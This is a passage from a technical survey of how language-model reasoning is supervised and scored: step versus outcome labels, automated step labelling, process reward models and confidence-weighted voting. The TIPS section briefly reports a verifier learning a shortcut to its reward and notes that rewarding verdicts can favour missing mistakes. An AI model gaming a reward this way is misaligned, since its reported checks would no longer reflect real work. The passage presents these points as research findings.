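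Difficulty probably contributed as well. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that another one failed provides little information. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a preprint on the theory of supervision, explains that outcome labels provide evidence about a step only through differences in how often solutions succeed. Suppose that solutions containing a certain right step succeed 2% of the time and that solutions with a wrong step in its place never do. Fifty solutions with the right step still have a 36% chance of all failing, in which case the outcome labels for the two steps would be the same, although a person reading the steps could tell them apart immediately.

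However, the gap in the OpenAI study appeared at every difficulty level in MATH, including the easiest fifth of problems, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. The selection method could also matter, since a single overrated solution does more harm in best-of-N than in a weighted vote. Lightman's group found that a weighted vote did not noticeably improve their results, but they did not repeat the DeepMind procedure with 96 samples. Neither study varied difficulty, label count and selection method separately.

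The DeepMind group had people check the returned solutions for errors in their reasoning. The OpenAI group judged its verifiers by final answers alone, so its 78.2% does not measure how often every step of the chosen solution was correct.

### Whether outcome labels could be enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome labels are not much weaker than step labels, even though they leave the credit-assignment problem of working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result. Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded solutions. Each solution has H steps, and each step earns a reward that depends on the step and the state in which the model takes it. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total.

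The method fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards in each solution add up as closely as possible to its recorded total. But errors in the fitted rewards can cancel out. If one step's reward is 0.4 too high and another's is 0.4 too low, the totals are still right for every solution that contains both steps. A newly trained model that takes only the overrated step would then get too high a score.

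The proof shows that such cancellation is limited when different solutions pass through the same state. Mistakes before that state would have to cancel the mistakes after it in every combination, which is impossible if either kind varies much. With n recorded solutions, the error in a new model's estimated average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage, the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a step in a given state and how often the recorded solutions did. To keep the error fixed, n has to grow in proportion to H³ and C. Under this guarantee, solutions with four times as many steps therefore require 64 times as many solutions, although fewer may be enough in practice.

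C concerns individual steps. Suppose that a task has ten steps with two options at each, that the state records only the number of steps taken, and that the recorded solutions were generated by choosing at random. A new model that always takes the first option takes it twice as often as the recorded solutions did, so C is 2. But the model follows one complete path 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision could depend on that larger ratio. Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

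This conclusion is hard to apply to language models that write text token by token. For these models, the state is all the text so far, so two different solutions never return to the same state once they diverge, and the ratio for the last step is as large as the ratio for the complete path. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method for training language models on human preferences. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee may require far too much data to be useful.

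The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Human step labels do not add up this way. In the pen problem, the solution that took pens from 12 boxes has the same outcome as the fully correct one but different step labels. A method that learns only from totals gets no signal to penalize that mistake, so the theorem does not show that outcome labels can prevent trace errors.

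Factors that grow as a power of H can be large in practice. The preprint *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that outcome supervision can require about n/ln n times as many examples as process supervision, where n is now the number of steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is compatible with the theorem. Even with fewer examples, people who label all 20 steps of each solution make about three times as many judgments as they would by labelling outcomes.

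The theorem applies to data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied learners that gather their own data as they explore, and found problems that are easy with feedback on every step but much harder with feedback only at the end.

Jia and colleagues also proved that scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success, then adding up the scores, ranks right solutions to a question above wrong ones. Suppose a solution's chance of ending correctly goes from 0.3 to 0.4 after one step and to 1 after the next. The changes, 0.1 and 0.6, add up to 0.7, which is the final result (1) minus the starting chance (0.3). The starting chance is the same for every solution to a question, so differences in the totals depend only on the final results. Adding up the chances themselves can fail, because a solution that looks promising for a long time and then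 goes wrong may get a higher total than one that looks doubtful until it succeeds.

### Linking step scores to the final answer

A score for each step and a prediction of the final answer can also come from the same model. In a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, introduced conditional reward modelling. For each step t, their verifier predicts h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at that step if it has not gone wrong before. "Going wrong" means entering a state from which the reasoning can no longer reach the right answer. The probability that a solution with T steps ends correctly is then

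S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

If a three-step solution has h values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, its chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The chance that its first error is at step 1 is 0.1, at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The four probabilities add up to 1.

Training uses labels for both the final answer and the first mistake. It raises S(T) for solutions with right answers. For solutions with wrong answers, it lowers S(T) and raises the probability that the first mistake is at the labelled step. Lightman's group also multiplied step probabilities, but they trained each one separately and did not train the product to predict the final answer.

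Zhang and colleagues trained this and several other verifiers on the same machine-made step labels. The table shows the results on MATH-500 when verifiers based on two different models chose among 128 solutions. A majority vote over the same solutions was right 44.8% of the time.

| Verifier | Based on Qwen2.5-3B | Based on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-supervised | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| Standard process-supervised | 54.6% | 47.6% |
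| Conditional | 56.6% | 50.6% |

The conditional verifier also beat the two other designs, although its lead over the better one on the Qwen model was only 0.8 percentage points, or four problems. On an easier set of word problems, the standard process-supervised verifier based on Llama did slightly better, at 68.9% against 68.5%. For 90.2% of the MATH-500 problems, at least one of the 128 solutions was right, so even the best verifier missed many right answers.

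The experiment also shows how much labels for the location of the first mistake matter. When Zhang and colleagues removed them all, leaving only outcome labels, the accuracy of the conditional verifier based on Qwen with 128 samples fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the majority vote. Without the location labels, the verifier also did worse with 128 samples than with eight, where its accuracy was 47.0%. Restoring a tenth of the labels raised accuracy with 128 samples to 47.6%, and restoring half raised it to 55.0%. The ordinary outcome-supervised verifier reached 49.2% without any location labels, so some of the loss came from using a design that depends on them.

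Step scores also let a system drop a bad solution before finishing it. In beam search, the system extends several partial solutions, keeps those with the highest scores and repeats. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator and 100 samples in total, the conditional verifier reached 64.1% on MATH-500, compared with 60.1% for the standard process-supervised verifier. But when Uesato and colleagues chose the best of many candidates at each step, the share of wrong answers rose by about one percentage point with the process-supervised verifier and three with the outcome-supervised one. In many of the failures, a valid next step existed but every candidate contained the same mistake, so the verifier had no good option to choose.

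The conditional method handles trace errors poorly because it treats every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is correct. It would therefore learn that taking 2 pens from each of 12 boxes was a correct step. Zhang and colleagues judged the chosen solutions by their final answers, so their results can't show how often this happens.

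## Step labels without human graders

Step labels are expensive because someone has to follow each solution closely enough to find where it goes wrong, and few people can do this on hard problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) faced this difficulty when they built *ProcessBench* from 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets that include olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in maths but hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators had to agree on the first wrong step, and the researchers dropped a solution if five annotators could not produce three matching verdicts. About 30% of the solutions were lost during annotation.

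Final answers are also a poorer substitute for step labels on hard problems, because more of the solutions that reach the right answer contain a wrong step. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### Continuing from each step

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled solution steps using only reference answers and computing time. They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model finish it several times, and compared each final answer with the reference answer. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is "right" if at least one does. With eight continuations per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

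These labels can be wrong even when the reference answer is right. In the pen problem, Maya buys 10 boxes of 12 pens and gives 2 boxes away, which leaves 96 pens. Suppose a solution says that she gave away 2 × 12 = 36 pens. Three of the eight continuations use the 36 and end in 84, while the other five correct it to 24 and end in 96. The false step therefore gets a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of "right".

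The solution that takes 2 pens from each of 12 boxes would do even better. Its reasoning is wrong, but 24 is the right number to subtract, so all eight continuations could reach 96 without correcting anything.

The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems. If the model reaches the right answer from a correct step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets the hard label "wrong".

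Drawing more continuations means that fewer correct steps are labelled wrong, but more false steps are labelled right. If the model recovers from a certain false step in 10% of continuations, the chance that the hard label is "right" is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Math-Shepherd compared hard labels with hand-marked labels for 160 GSM8K steps and found that four continuations gave 86% accuracy. Accuracy fell with more continuations, and the paper suggests false positives as the cause.

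The labels still produced useful verifiers. When the group chose among 256 solutions from DeepSeek-67B, best-of-N with their verifier solved 47.0% of MATH-500, compared with 45.3% for an outcome-supervised verifier and 45.4% for a majority vote. On MATH, their labels also gave better results than the human labels in PRM800K. The group suggested that this was because their dataset was four times larger and because the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test.

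### Predicting success is different from checking a step

A larger comparison favoured human labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with continuations and once by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge each step. They trained a verifier on each set of labels and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

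They tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, where a verifier has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that every step is right. The test ignores later steps because it is often debatable whether a step that correctly follows from a mistake is itself right. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the first wrong step and b is the share of flawless solutions it passes. A verifier that passes everything scores 0 because a is 0.

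| Source of step labels | F1, all four sets | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, although those labels covered only MATH problems and made up the smallest dataset. The human-labelled solutions also differed from the others, so the labels may not be the only reason for the result. Labels from continuations and from the model judge can be compared directly because both methods labelled the same solutions.

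Zhang's group attributes the result to the fact that continuations estimate a solution's chance of success from a given point, which depends on the later steps and on the model that writes them. An outcome-supervised verifier predicts the same chance when it scores an unfinished solution. On Omni-MATH, the verifier trained on continuations found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and passed only 54% of error-free ones.

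The order reverses in the last column of the table, which shows best-of-8 accuracy averaged over seven sets of problems. The verifier trained on continuations scored highest and the one trained on human labels lowest, although the differences are small and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a verifier gains nothing by rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step, and it loses if it picks a solution with a wrong answer instead. A verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the mistake in only 3.8% of ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer and a wrong step, compared with 38.2% for the verifier trained on human labels.

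The type of label also affects how to score a whole solution. Multiplying step scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is right. But a score learned from continuations already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying counts the same uncertainty several times. If four steps each score 0.5, the product is 0.06, even though the estimated chance of reaching the right answer is still 0.5. For verifiers trained this way, Zhang's group got better results using only the last step's score.

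To improve the labels, they kept only solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. About 40% of the data remained, and a verifier trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final verifiers, trained on more data filtered this way, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The smaller one also scored 67.6% in the best-of-8 test, beating the majority vote.

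In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues used a similar filter that requires several language models to agree on where the error is. They also found that verifiers trained on maths worked on code. When choosing among programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a maths-trained verifier scored 22.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 18.7% for a code-trained verifier and 15.6% for a majority vote. Language models had labelled the code data, so poor labels could have lowered the code-trained verifier's score.

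### Pooling written checks

Generative verifiers can also label individual steps. Two of these, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, were trained on checks written by large reasoning models. Their developers used human labels or continuations to filter out bad checks, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026).

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used neither human labels nor reference answers. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 maths problems and had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model check every solution 16 times. They labelled each step by majority vote over the 16 checks. They then picked a random check that agreed with the vote on every step and used it as a training example for a 14-billion-parameter verifier.

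| Checks used for training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| A single check | 63.9 |
| Checks made with the reference answer | 66.4 |
| Chosen by a vote on the final verdict | 66.6 |
| Chosen by a vote on each step | 67.5 |

Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker that sees the reference answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. Voting over checks made without the reference answer beat checks made with it by only 1.1 points, and the checks made with it were apparently not put to a vote, so the experiment does not show that reference answers are useless. The gain from voting over a single check is larger and does not require a checker larger than the verifier. With a 14-billion-parameter checker, voting on each step raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1.

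The verifiers in the table learned to output only the labels and a final verdict. A version that also learned to write out its reasons scored slightly lower, at 65.7.

Voting on each step is self-agreement again, applied to the checker instead of the solver, so it removes occasional errors but reinforces regular ones. If each of 16 independent checks has a 30% chance of missing an error, a vote over them, with ties broken at random, misses it about 5% of the time. If that chance is 70%, the vote misses the error about 95% of the time.

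Voting also tolerates fewer errors on steps than on answers. A right answer can win with only 30% of the samples if the other samples split among many wrong answers. A step has only two possible labels, so all the wrong votes go to the same one, and voting helps only where the checker is right more than half the time.

That condition is easier to meet for a single step than for a whole problem. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps without seeing the machine-made labels. A single check agreed with their labels on 76% of the steps, and the vote agreed on 89%. If the checker had the same 24% chance of error on every step, a vote over 16 independent checks would get only about 1% of the labels wrong. Most of the 11% of steps where the vote disagreed with the human labels are therefore probably ones that the checker usually misjudges or that people would also dispute. More checks would not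 help with either kind.

### Steps that rules can check

Software can label steps without a language model if the task has exact rules. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used planning problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a solver moves discs between pegs, and Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes around a grid. Each move counts as a reasoning step. A planning program that always finds a shortest solution determines how good the move is, and the move gets one of five scores:

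- 0 if the rules forbid it
- 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable
- 0.5 if the best plan from there has to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 if it is allowed but not part of any shortest plan
- 1 if it belongs to a shortest plan

For example, pushing a Sokoban box into a corner where it does not belong would be labelled 0.25, because the agent can never pull it out. Pisano and Navigli labelled nearly a million steps from 14,714 problems this way, using ordinary processors. They then used templates to turn the moves into sentences, which they added to existing maths datasets.

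The extra data helped most where the original labels were poor. With Math-Shepherd's labels, it raised a 7-billion-parameter verifier's F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0. With human labels, it raised F1 from 60.6 to 62.9, although the score on Omni-MATH fell slightly. The 7-billion-parameter verifier from Zhang's group, already the strongest of its size, improved only from 73.5 to 73.6. Its average F1 on subjects outside maths, such as biology, medicine and logic, rose more, from 28.2 to 31.8, but remained low.

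Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, applied rules to assessing the risk of bias in medical studies, which researchers do before combining the studies' results. The guidelines for this task set out criteria and decision paths, so a program can check whether each step of a model's assessment follows them. Pronesti and colleagues used these checks as rewards in training and reported an F1 6.5% higher than when they rewarded only the final label. The program can check that a decision follows from the earlier ones, but few kinds of reasoning have such a complete set of rules.

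### Rewarding only the final verdict

Two preprints from September 2026 give conflicting evidence on how much step labels still matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a verifier trained on machine-made pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the best result came from a verifier with large-scale step supervision. In the other preprint, Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a better verifier with no step labels.

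TIPS gives a language model a problem and a solution. The model checks the solution in writing, labels each step, and then judges whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward of 1 if that judgment is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with higher rewards more likely, including their reasoning and step labels.

The method relies on step checking being a good way to reach the correct verdict. In one example, a solution has to evaluate 0 raised to a huge positive power, but it cites the rule that any positive number to the power 0 is 1 and answers 1. Before any TIPS training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model detected that the solution had swapped the base and the exponent, labelled that step wrong and rejected the answer. If careful checks like this lead to correct verdicts more often than careless ones do, rewarding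 correct verdicts also rewards careful checking.

Training on 3,200 solutions labelled by final answer raised the ProcessBench F1 of this model's reasoning version from 60.3 to 85.2. The table compares this version with other verifiers and with models prompted to check steps without special training.

| Verifier | Source of its labels | F1, all four sets | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | continuations | 28.9 | 7.7 |
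| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K data | people | 56.5 | 44.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | people and a stronger model | 59.1 | 52.9 |
| GenPRM-32B | continuations and a stronger model | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | continuations and a model judge | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | final answers only | 85.2 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none (prompted) | 79.3 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | none (prompted) | 79.4 | 69.1 |
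| o1-mini | none (prompted) | 87.9 | 82.4 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored highest. The trained verifiers started from different models and used different data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the labels.

A more controlled experiment shows that the written check is essential. Fan and colleagues found that the same kind of training raised the F1 of the non-reasoning Qwen3-4B model by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels alone. Two older methods that derive step scores from final-answer labels without written reasoning reached F1 scores of only 41.5 and 45.3 on this model, even with about 60 times as many training solutions.

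Fan and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how much the written check must reveal about the steps. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y the true step labels, Z the written check, and R the information the model has before it starts writing. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the number of bits of information the check adds about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the check, H_b(P) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verdict's error rate P, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

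The counts in ProcessBench show when the bound is useful. Half the solutions in each set have right answers, so if the model has no information before it starts writing about whether its answer will be right, the first term is 1 bit. With a 10% error rate, the second is 0.47 bits. Knowing whether a GSM8K solution contains a wrong step leaves only 0.11 bits of uncertainty about whether its answer is right, so the check must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.11 = 0.42 bits of information about the steps. On Omni-MATH, where many right answers follow from flawed reasoning, that uncertainty can be as high as 0.70 bits. The right side could then be negative, in which case the bound would guarantee nothing. The trained model's F1 of 80.0 on Omni-MATH is therefore an experimental finding that the theory does not explain.

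Trace errors also mean that careful checking can receive a lower reward. If the model notices that Maya did not take 2 pens from each of 12 boxes and rejects the answer 96, it gets a reward of 0. If it misses the mistake and accepts the answer, it gets 1. The model can still get the reward by marking the step wrong and accepting the answer, but training on this reward does not teach it to find the mistake.

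TIPS can fail in other ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts kept improving during training, but its step checking peaked early and then declined, probably because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. On tasks where a model uses tools over many turns, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. A model can fail such a task by leaving out a necessary action, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

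Better step checking also barely improved the choice of answers. In a best-of-8 test on five sets of maths problems, the trained reasoning model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 72.8% before training and 67.8% for a majority vote.

### Problems too hard for people to grade

Methods that use reference answers fail on problems nobody has solved. One option is to train a verifier on easier problems and hope it can judge harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on MATH, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. They trained solution generators and verifiers on levels 1 to 3 only and used them on all five. They expected verifiers to transfer better than generators, because judging a solution is often easier than finding one and because a hard problem may consist of familiar kinds of steps.

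On levels 4 and 5, weighting each sample's vote by its verifier score clearly beat a majority vote over the same samples. With a 34-billion-parameter model and 1,024 samples per problem, the system solved 52.5% of MATH-500, although people had supervised only the easy problems. Training a verifier on both step labels and final-answer labels worked best with the PRM800K data, but adding final-answer labels did not significantly help with the Math-Shepherd data.

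The experiment tests a modest gap in difficulty. Levels 3 and 4 come from the same competitions, and the model's original training data presumably included harder maths.

ProcessBench is a harder test because it includes problems from outside MATH, the only source of training data for the verifier that Zhang's group trained on human labels. That verifier located the first error in 48% of flawed solutions on MATH, 36% on OlympiadBench and 30% on Omni-MATH. The share of flawless solutions it accepted fell only from 90% to 86% across the same three sets. Its approval is therefore less reliable on harder problems, where it misses more errors. The verifier trained on continuations did much worse, with its F1 falling from 47.3 on MATH to 19.8 on Omni-MATH.

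The TIPS model's F1 fell less, from 87.7 on MATH to 80.0 on Omni-MATH, but Fan and colleagues did not design their study to test transfer from easy to hard problems. This evidence also covers only problems with known solutions, which ProcessBench's annotators needed to grade the hardest ones. A developer can measure how quickly a verifier gets worse as gradable problems become harder, but has to assume that the trend continues for problems beyond human experts.

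## How the signals compare when picking an answer

Once every sample has a score, a system needs a rule for weighing high scores against the number of samples that agree. A weighted vote accounts for both by adding up the scores of the samples that gave each answer.

### When a weighted vote overturns the majority

In the running example, six samples answer 84, three answer 96 (the right answer) and one answers 72. If a scorer gives each 84 a score of 0.3 and each 96 a score of 0.9, the totals are 1.8 and 2.7, so 96 wins. If the scorer makes the same mistake as the model and gives each 84 a score of 0.8, the total for 84 rises to 4.8 and 84 wins.

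In general, the total for an answer is its number of samples, n, times their mean score, m. A minority answer b therefore beats the majority answer a when n_b × m_b > n_a × m_a, or

m_b / m_a > n_a / n_b.

For the less common answer to win, the ratio of the mean scores has to exceed the ratio of the counts. Here the mean score for 96 must be more than twice that for 84, which is impossible if scores cannot exceed 1 and the mean for 84 is 0.5 or higher. If nine samples gave one answer and one gave another, the majority's mean score would have to be below about 0.11 for the single sample to win.

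The scorer that gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones ranks every right sample above every wrong one, but a weighted vote with its scores still returns 84. Best-of-N would return 96, and so would a vote among the five highest-scoring samples, because three of those five would be 96s. Best-of-N and the top-five vote depend on the order of the scores, while a weighted vote depends on their ratios. The weighted vote is safer when one wrong sample gets an inflated score. If the lone 72 scored 0.95, best-of-N would return it, but 72 would get a total of only 0.95 in a weighted vote.

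A developer can rescale the scores before adding them up. Taubenfeld and colleagues replace each score c with a weight proportional to exp(c/T), where T is a temperature like the one used in sampling. If all samples with the same answer have the same score, the minority answer wins when its score is higher by more than T × ln(n_a/n_b), where n_a and n_b are the numbers of samples for the majority and minority answers. For example, if the minority answer scores 0.9 and the majority answer scores 0.8 with twice as many samples, the minority answer wins only if T is below about 0.14. A very high T gives a majority vote and a T near zero gives best-of-N, so choosing T means choosing how much to trust the scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T using marked answers from a tenth of their data.

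Weighting can also reduce the number of samples a vote needs. In their example, a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. A majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If right answers get twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten samples are enough. With many samples, this weighting also lowers the success rate the model needs for the vote to pick the right answer, from one-half to one-third. In the running example, the right answer would only tie with 84, because the model gives it half as often.

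### A test of 280 combinations

Althoubi tested whether a model's own confidence signals make good voting weights. He drew eight samples on each of 1,171 questions from five tests, using eight models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families. (He counted a Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off as two models.) He used six signals as weights:

- the output of a probe trained on the model's activations
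- the uncertainty of its next-token predictions
- the log-probability of its answer
- the length of the solution
- agreement among the samples
- the number of hedging words such as "maybe"

The seventh weight was a learned combination of the other six. In 280 comparisons across eight models and five tests, none of the seven weights beat the majority vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons.

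Weighted and majority votes picked the same answer in 98.5% of the 65,576 cases, where a case is one weighting method applied to one model's samples on one question. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the majority vote was right in the rest of these cases, weighting raised overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. This fits the average gains Althoubi reports of 0.15 points on the 500-question test and 0.61 points on the 90-question test.

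The study shows that these weights make little difference with eight samples, but it could not have detected a small, consistent benefit in any one combination. At a disagreement rate of 1.5%, the two votes differ on about eight of 500 questions. Even if the weighted vote won all eight, the difference would not be significant after correcting for 280 comparisons, which requires at least 13 wins and no losses.

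Weighting votes by agreement also could not have changed the winner, except by breaking ties. If each sample's weight is the share of samples with its answer, 84 gets 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and 96 gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which widens the majority's lead. The learned combination had a similar problem because agreement had the largest coefficient in all eight models. None of the weights came from an outside verifier, and Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

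### Why a good score can leave the vote unchanged

Multiplying all the scores for one question by the same positive number multiplies every answer's total by that number, so the same answer wins. Information in the scores about how hard the question is therefore doesn't affect the vote, however much it raises the pooled AUROC.

In Althoubi's data, for example, shorter solutions were more often right, and length alone had an AUROC of up to 0.965 on AMC competition problems. A hard problem probably makes all of a model's solutions long, so length can show which questions to doubt without showing which answer is right. The number of hedging words mostly reflected length too. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it had an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

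Bahuguna's margins between the chosen option letter and the next most likely one also separated right samples from wrong ones across questions, but not among samples of the same question. Across the whole test, the odds in favour of the chosen letter exceeded about 22,000 to one in 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 9.9). Among samples of the same question, the share was 1.4 points lower for right samples (uncertainty range 5.0 lower to 2.1 higher).

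Some training methods build in this limit. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues train a model to state a confidence that matches a target computed from ten samples. The target is the share of correct samples, adjusted upward if the wrong ones are scattered over many answers. Across six sets of questions, this training reduced average calibration error from 25.4% to 6.4% and raised AUROC from 0.565 to 0.673. But every answer to a question has the same target. In the running example, their formula gives about 0.33 for both 84 and 96, so if a model learned it perfectly, a vote weighted by confidence would give the same result as a majority vote. RLCR, the calibration reward from Damani and colleagues, scores each stated confidence against whether that answer was correct, so it at least rewards a model for telling 84 from 96.

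Whether a signal counts for or against a sample can also depend on whether the model is reasoning. When Althoubi fitted his learned combination to Qwen3-8B, a higher log-probability for the answer counted in a sample's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on, although the model's weights were the same. A developer who applied the non-reasoning rule in reasoning mode would therefore favour the wrong samples. Althoubi suggests that by the time a reasoning model writes its answer, the probability mostly reflects how firmly the reasoning has already fixed that answer.

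Right and wrong answers to the same question can differ in useful ways. Bahuguna describes work by Iwase and colleagues, who cut off a model's reasoning partway and had the model finish it again. The model reached the same answer again more often when the original solution was right. This held in all 20 combinations of model and test, with a within-question AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80. Checking this signal takes more compute than reading a probability, because the model has to write new text for every sample.

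Guessing puts an upper limit on what any of a model's own signals can achieve on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, and that nothing in its output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows the answer to a fraction K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. The highest possible AUROC is then

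K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions for which it chose a valid option. With four options, this implies that it knew 18% of the answers and guessed the rest, so more than half of its right answers were lucky. A signal that can only distinguish known answers from guesses has a maximum AUROC of 0.735, so the 0.605 for agreement is less poor than it looks. An outside verifier that knows the answer can exceed this limit.

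### Studies that found gains from confidence

Taubenfeld and colleagues reported that confidence weighting beat majority voting for nearly all of the nine models and four sets of questions they tested. The table shows averages for ten samples per question. The second column covers pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same question, and gives the share in which the method favoured the right one.

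| Source of the weights | Right response favoured | Samples a majority vote needed to match ten weighted ones | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no self-rating | 52.2% | 11.1 | 0.2% |
| Self-rating from 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 14.4 | 0.4% |
| Probability of the response | 59.0% | 14.6 | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 18.6 | 1.1% |

The methods that were better at comparing responses to the same question saved more samples. Even a relative accuracy gain of 1.1%, such as a rise from 70.0% to about 70.8%, can save many samples, because the accuracy of a majority vote rises slowly after the first few. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters on MATH, eight samples weighted by P(True) did better than 30 unweighted ones.

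P(True) adds little computation, since the model processes a prompt of about 20 tokens after each solution and software reads the probability of one more token. This requires a service that reveals that probability and doesn't have to process the whole solution again. Without stretching the scores, P(True) saved 32% of the samples instead of 46%, because its raw scores were close together. In two earlier attempts at confidence weighting, including one by Wang and colleagues in the original paper on self-consistency, researchers found little benefit and also reported scores that were too similar.

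Two doctoral students read 90 solutions, without knowing the model's confidence or the right answers, to see what P(True) reflected. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the solutions to which the model had given relatively low confidence and in 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Low confidence was associated with missing calculations and with answers that were not among the options. Because these faults can differ between solutions to the same question, they can help a system choose among its answers.

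These gains are compatible with Althoubi's results, since both studies found small average improvements. Taubenfeld's group pooled results from about 17,000 questions, which makes a small gain much easier to detect than in Althoubi's separate tests on 83 to 500 questions. Their models were ordinary chat models from 2024, while half of Althoubi's reasoned at length, which leaves fewer questions on which the vote is in doubt. Althoubi also apparently used a trained probe instead of P(True) to represent the model's judgment of its own answer, so his weights may have left out the most useful signal in Taubenfeld's study.

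### Verifiers and votes at equal cost

Comparisons between verifiers and votes usually give both the same number of solutions. This favours a generative verifier, which also needs computation to write its checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two methods at equal computing cost instead. They used the same model, or a version of it trained to verify, for solving and checking. If the system writes S solutions and V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

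S(1 + λV).

The trained verifiers could write checks up to twice as long as a solution, so the researchers set λ to 2. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times then takes as much compute as generating 65 solutions. With the compute needed to generate and check four solutions this way, a system could instead take a majority vote over 260.

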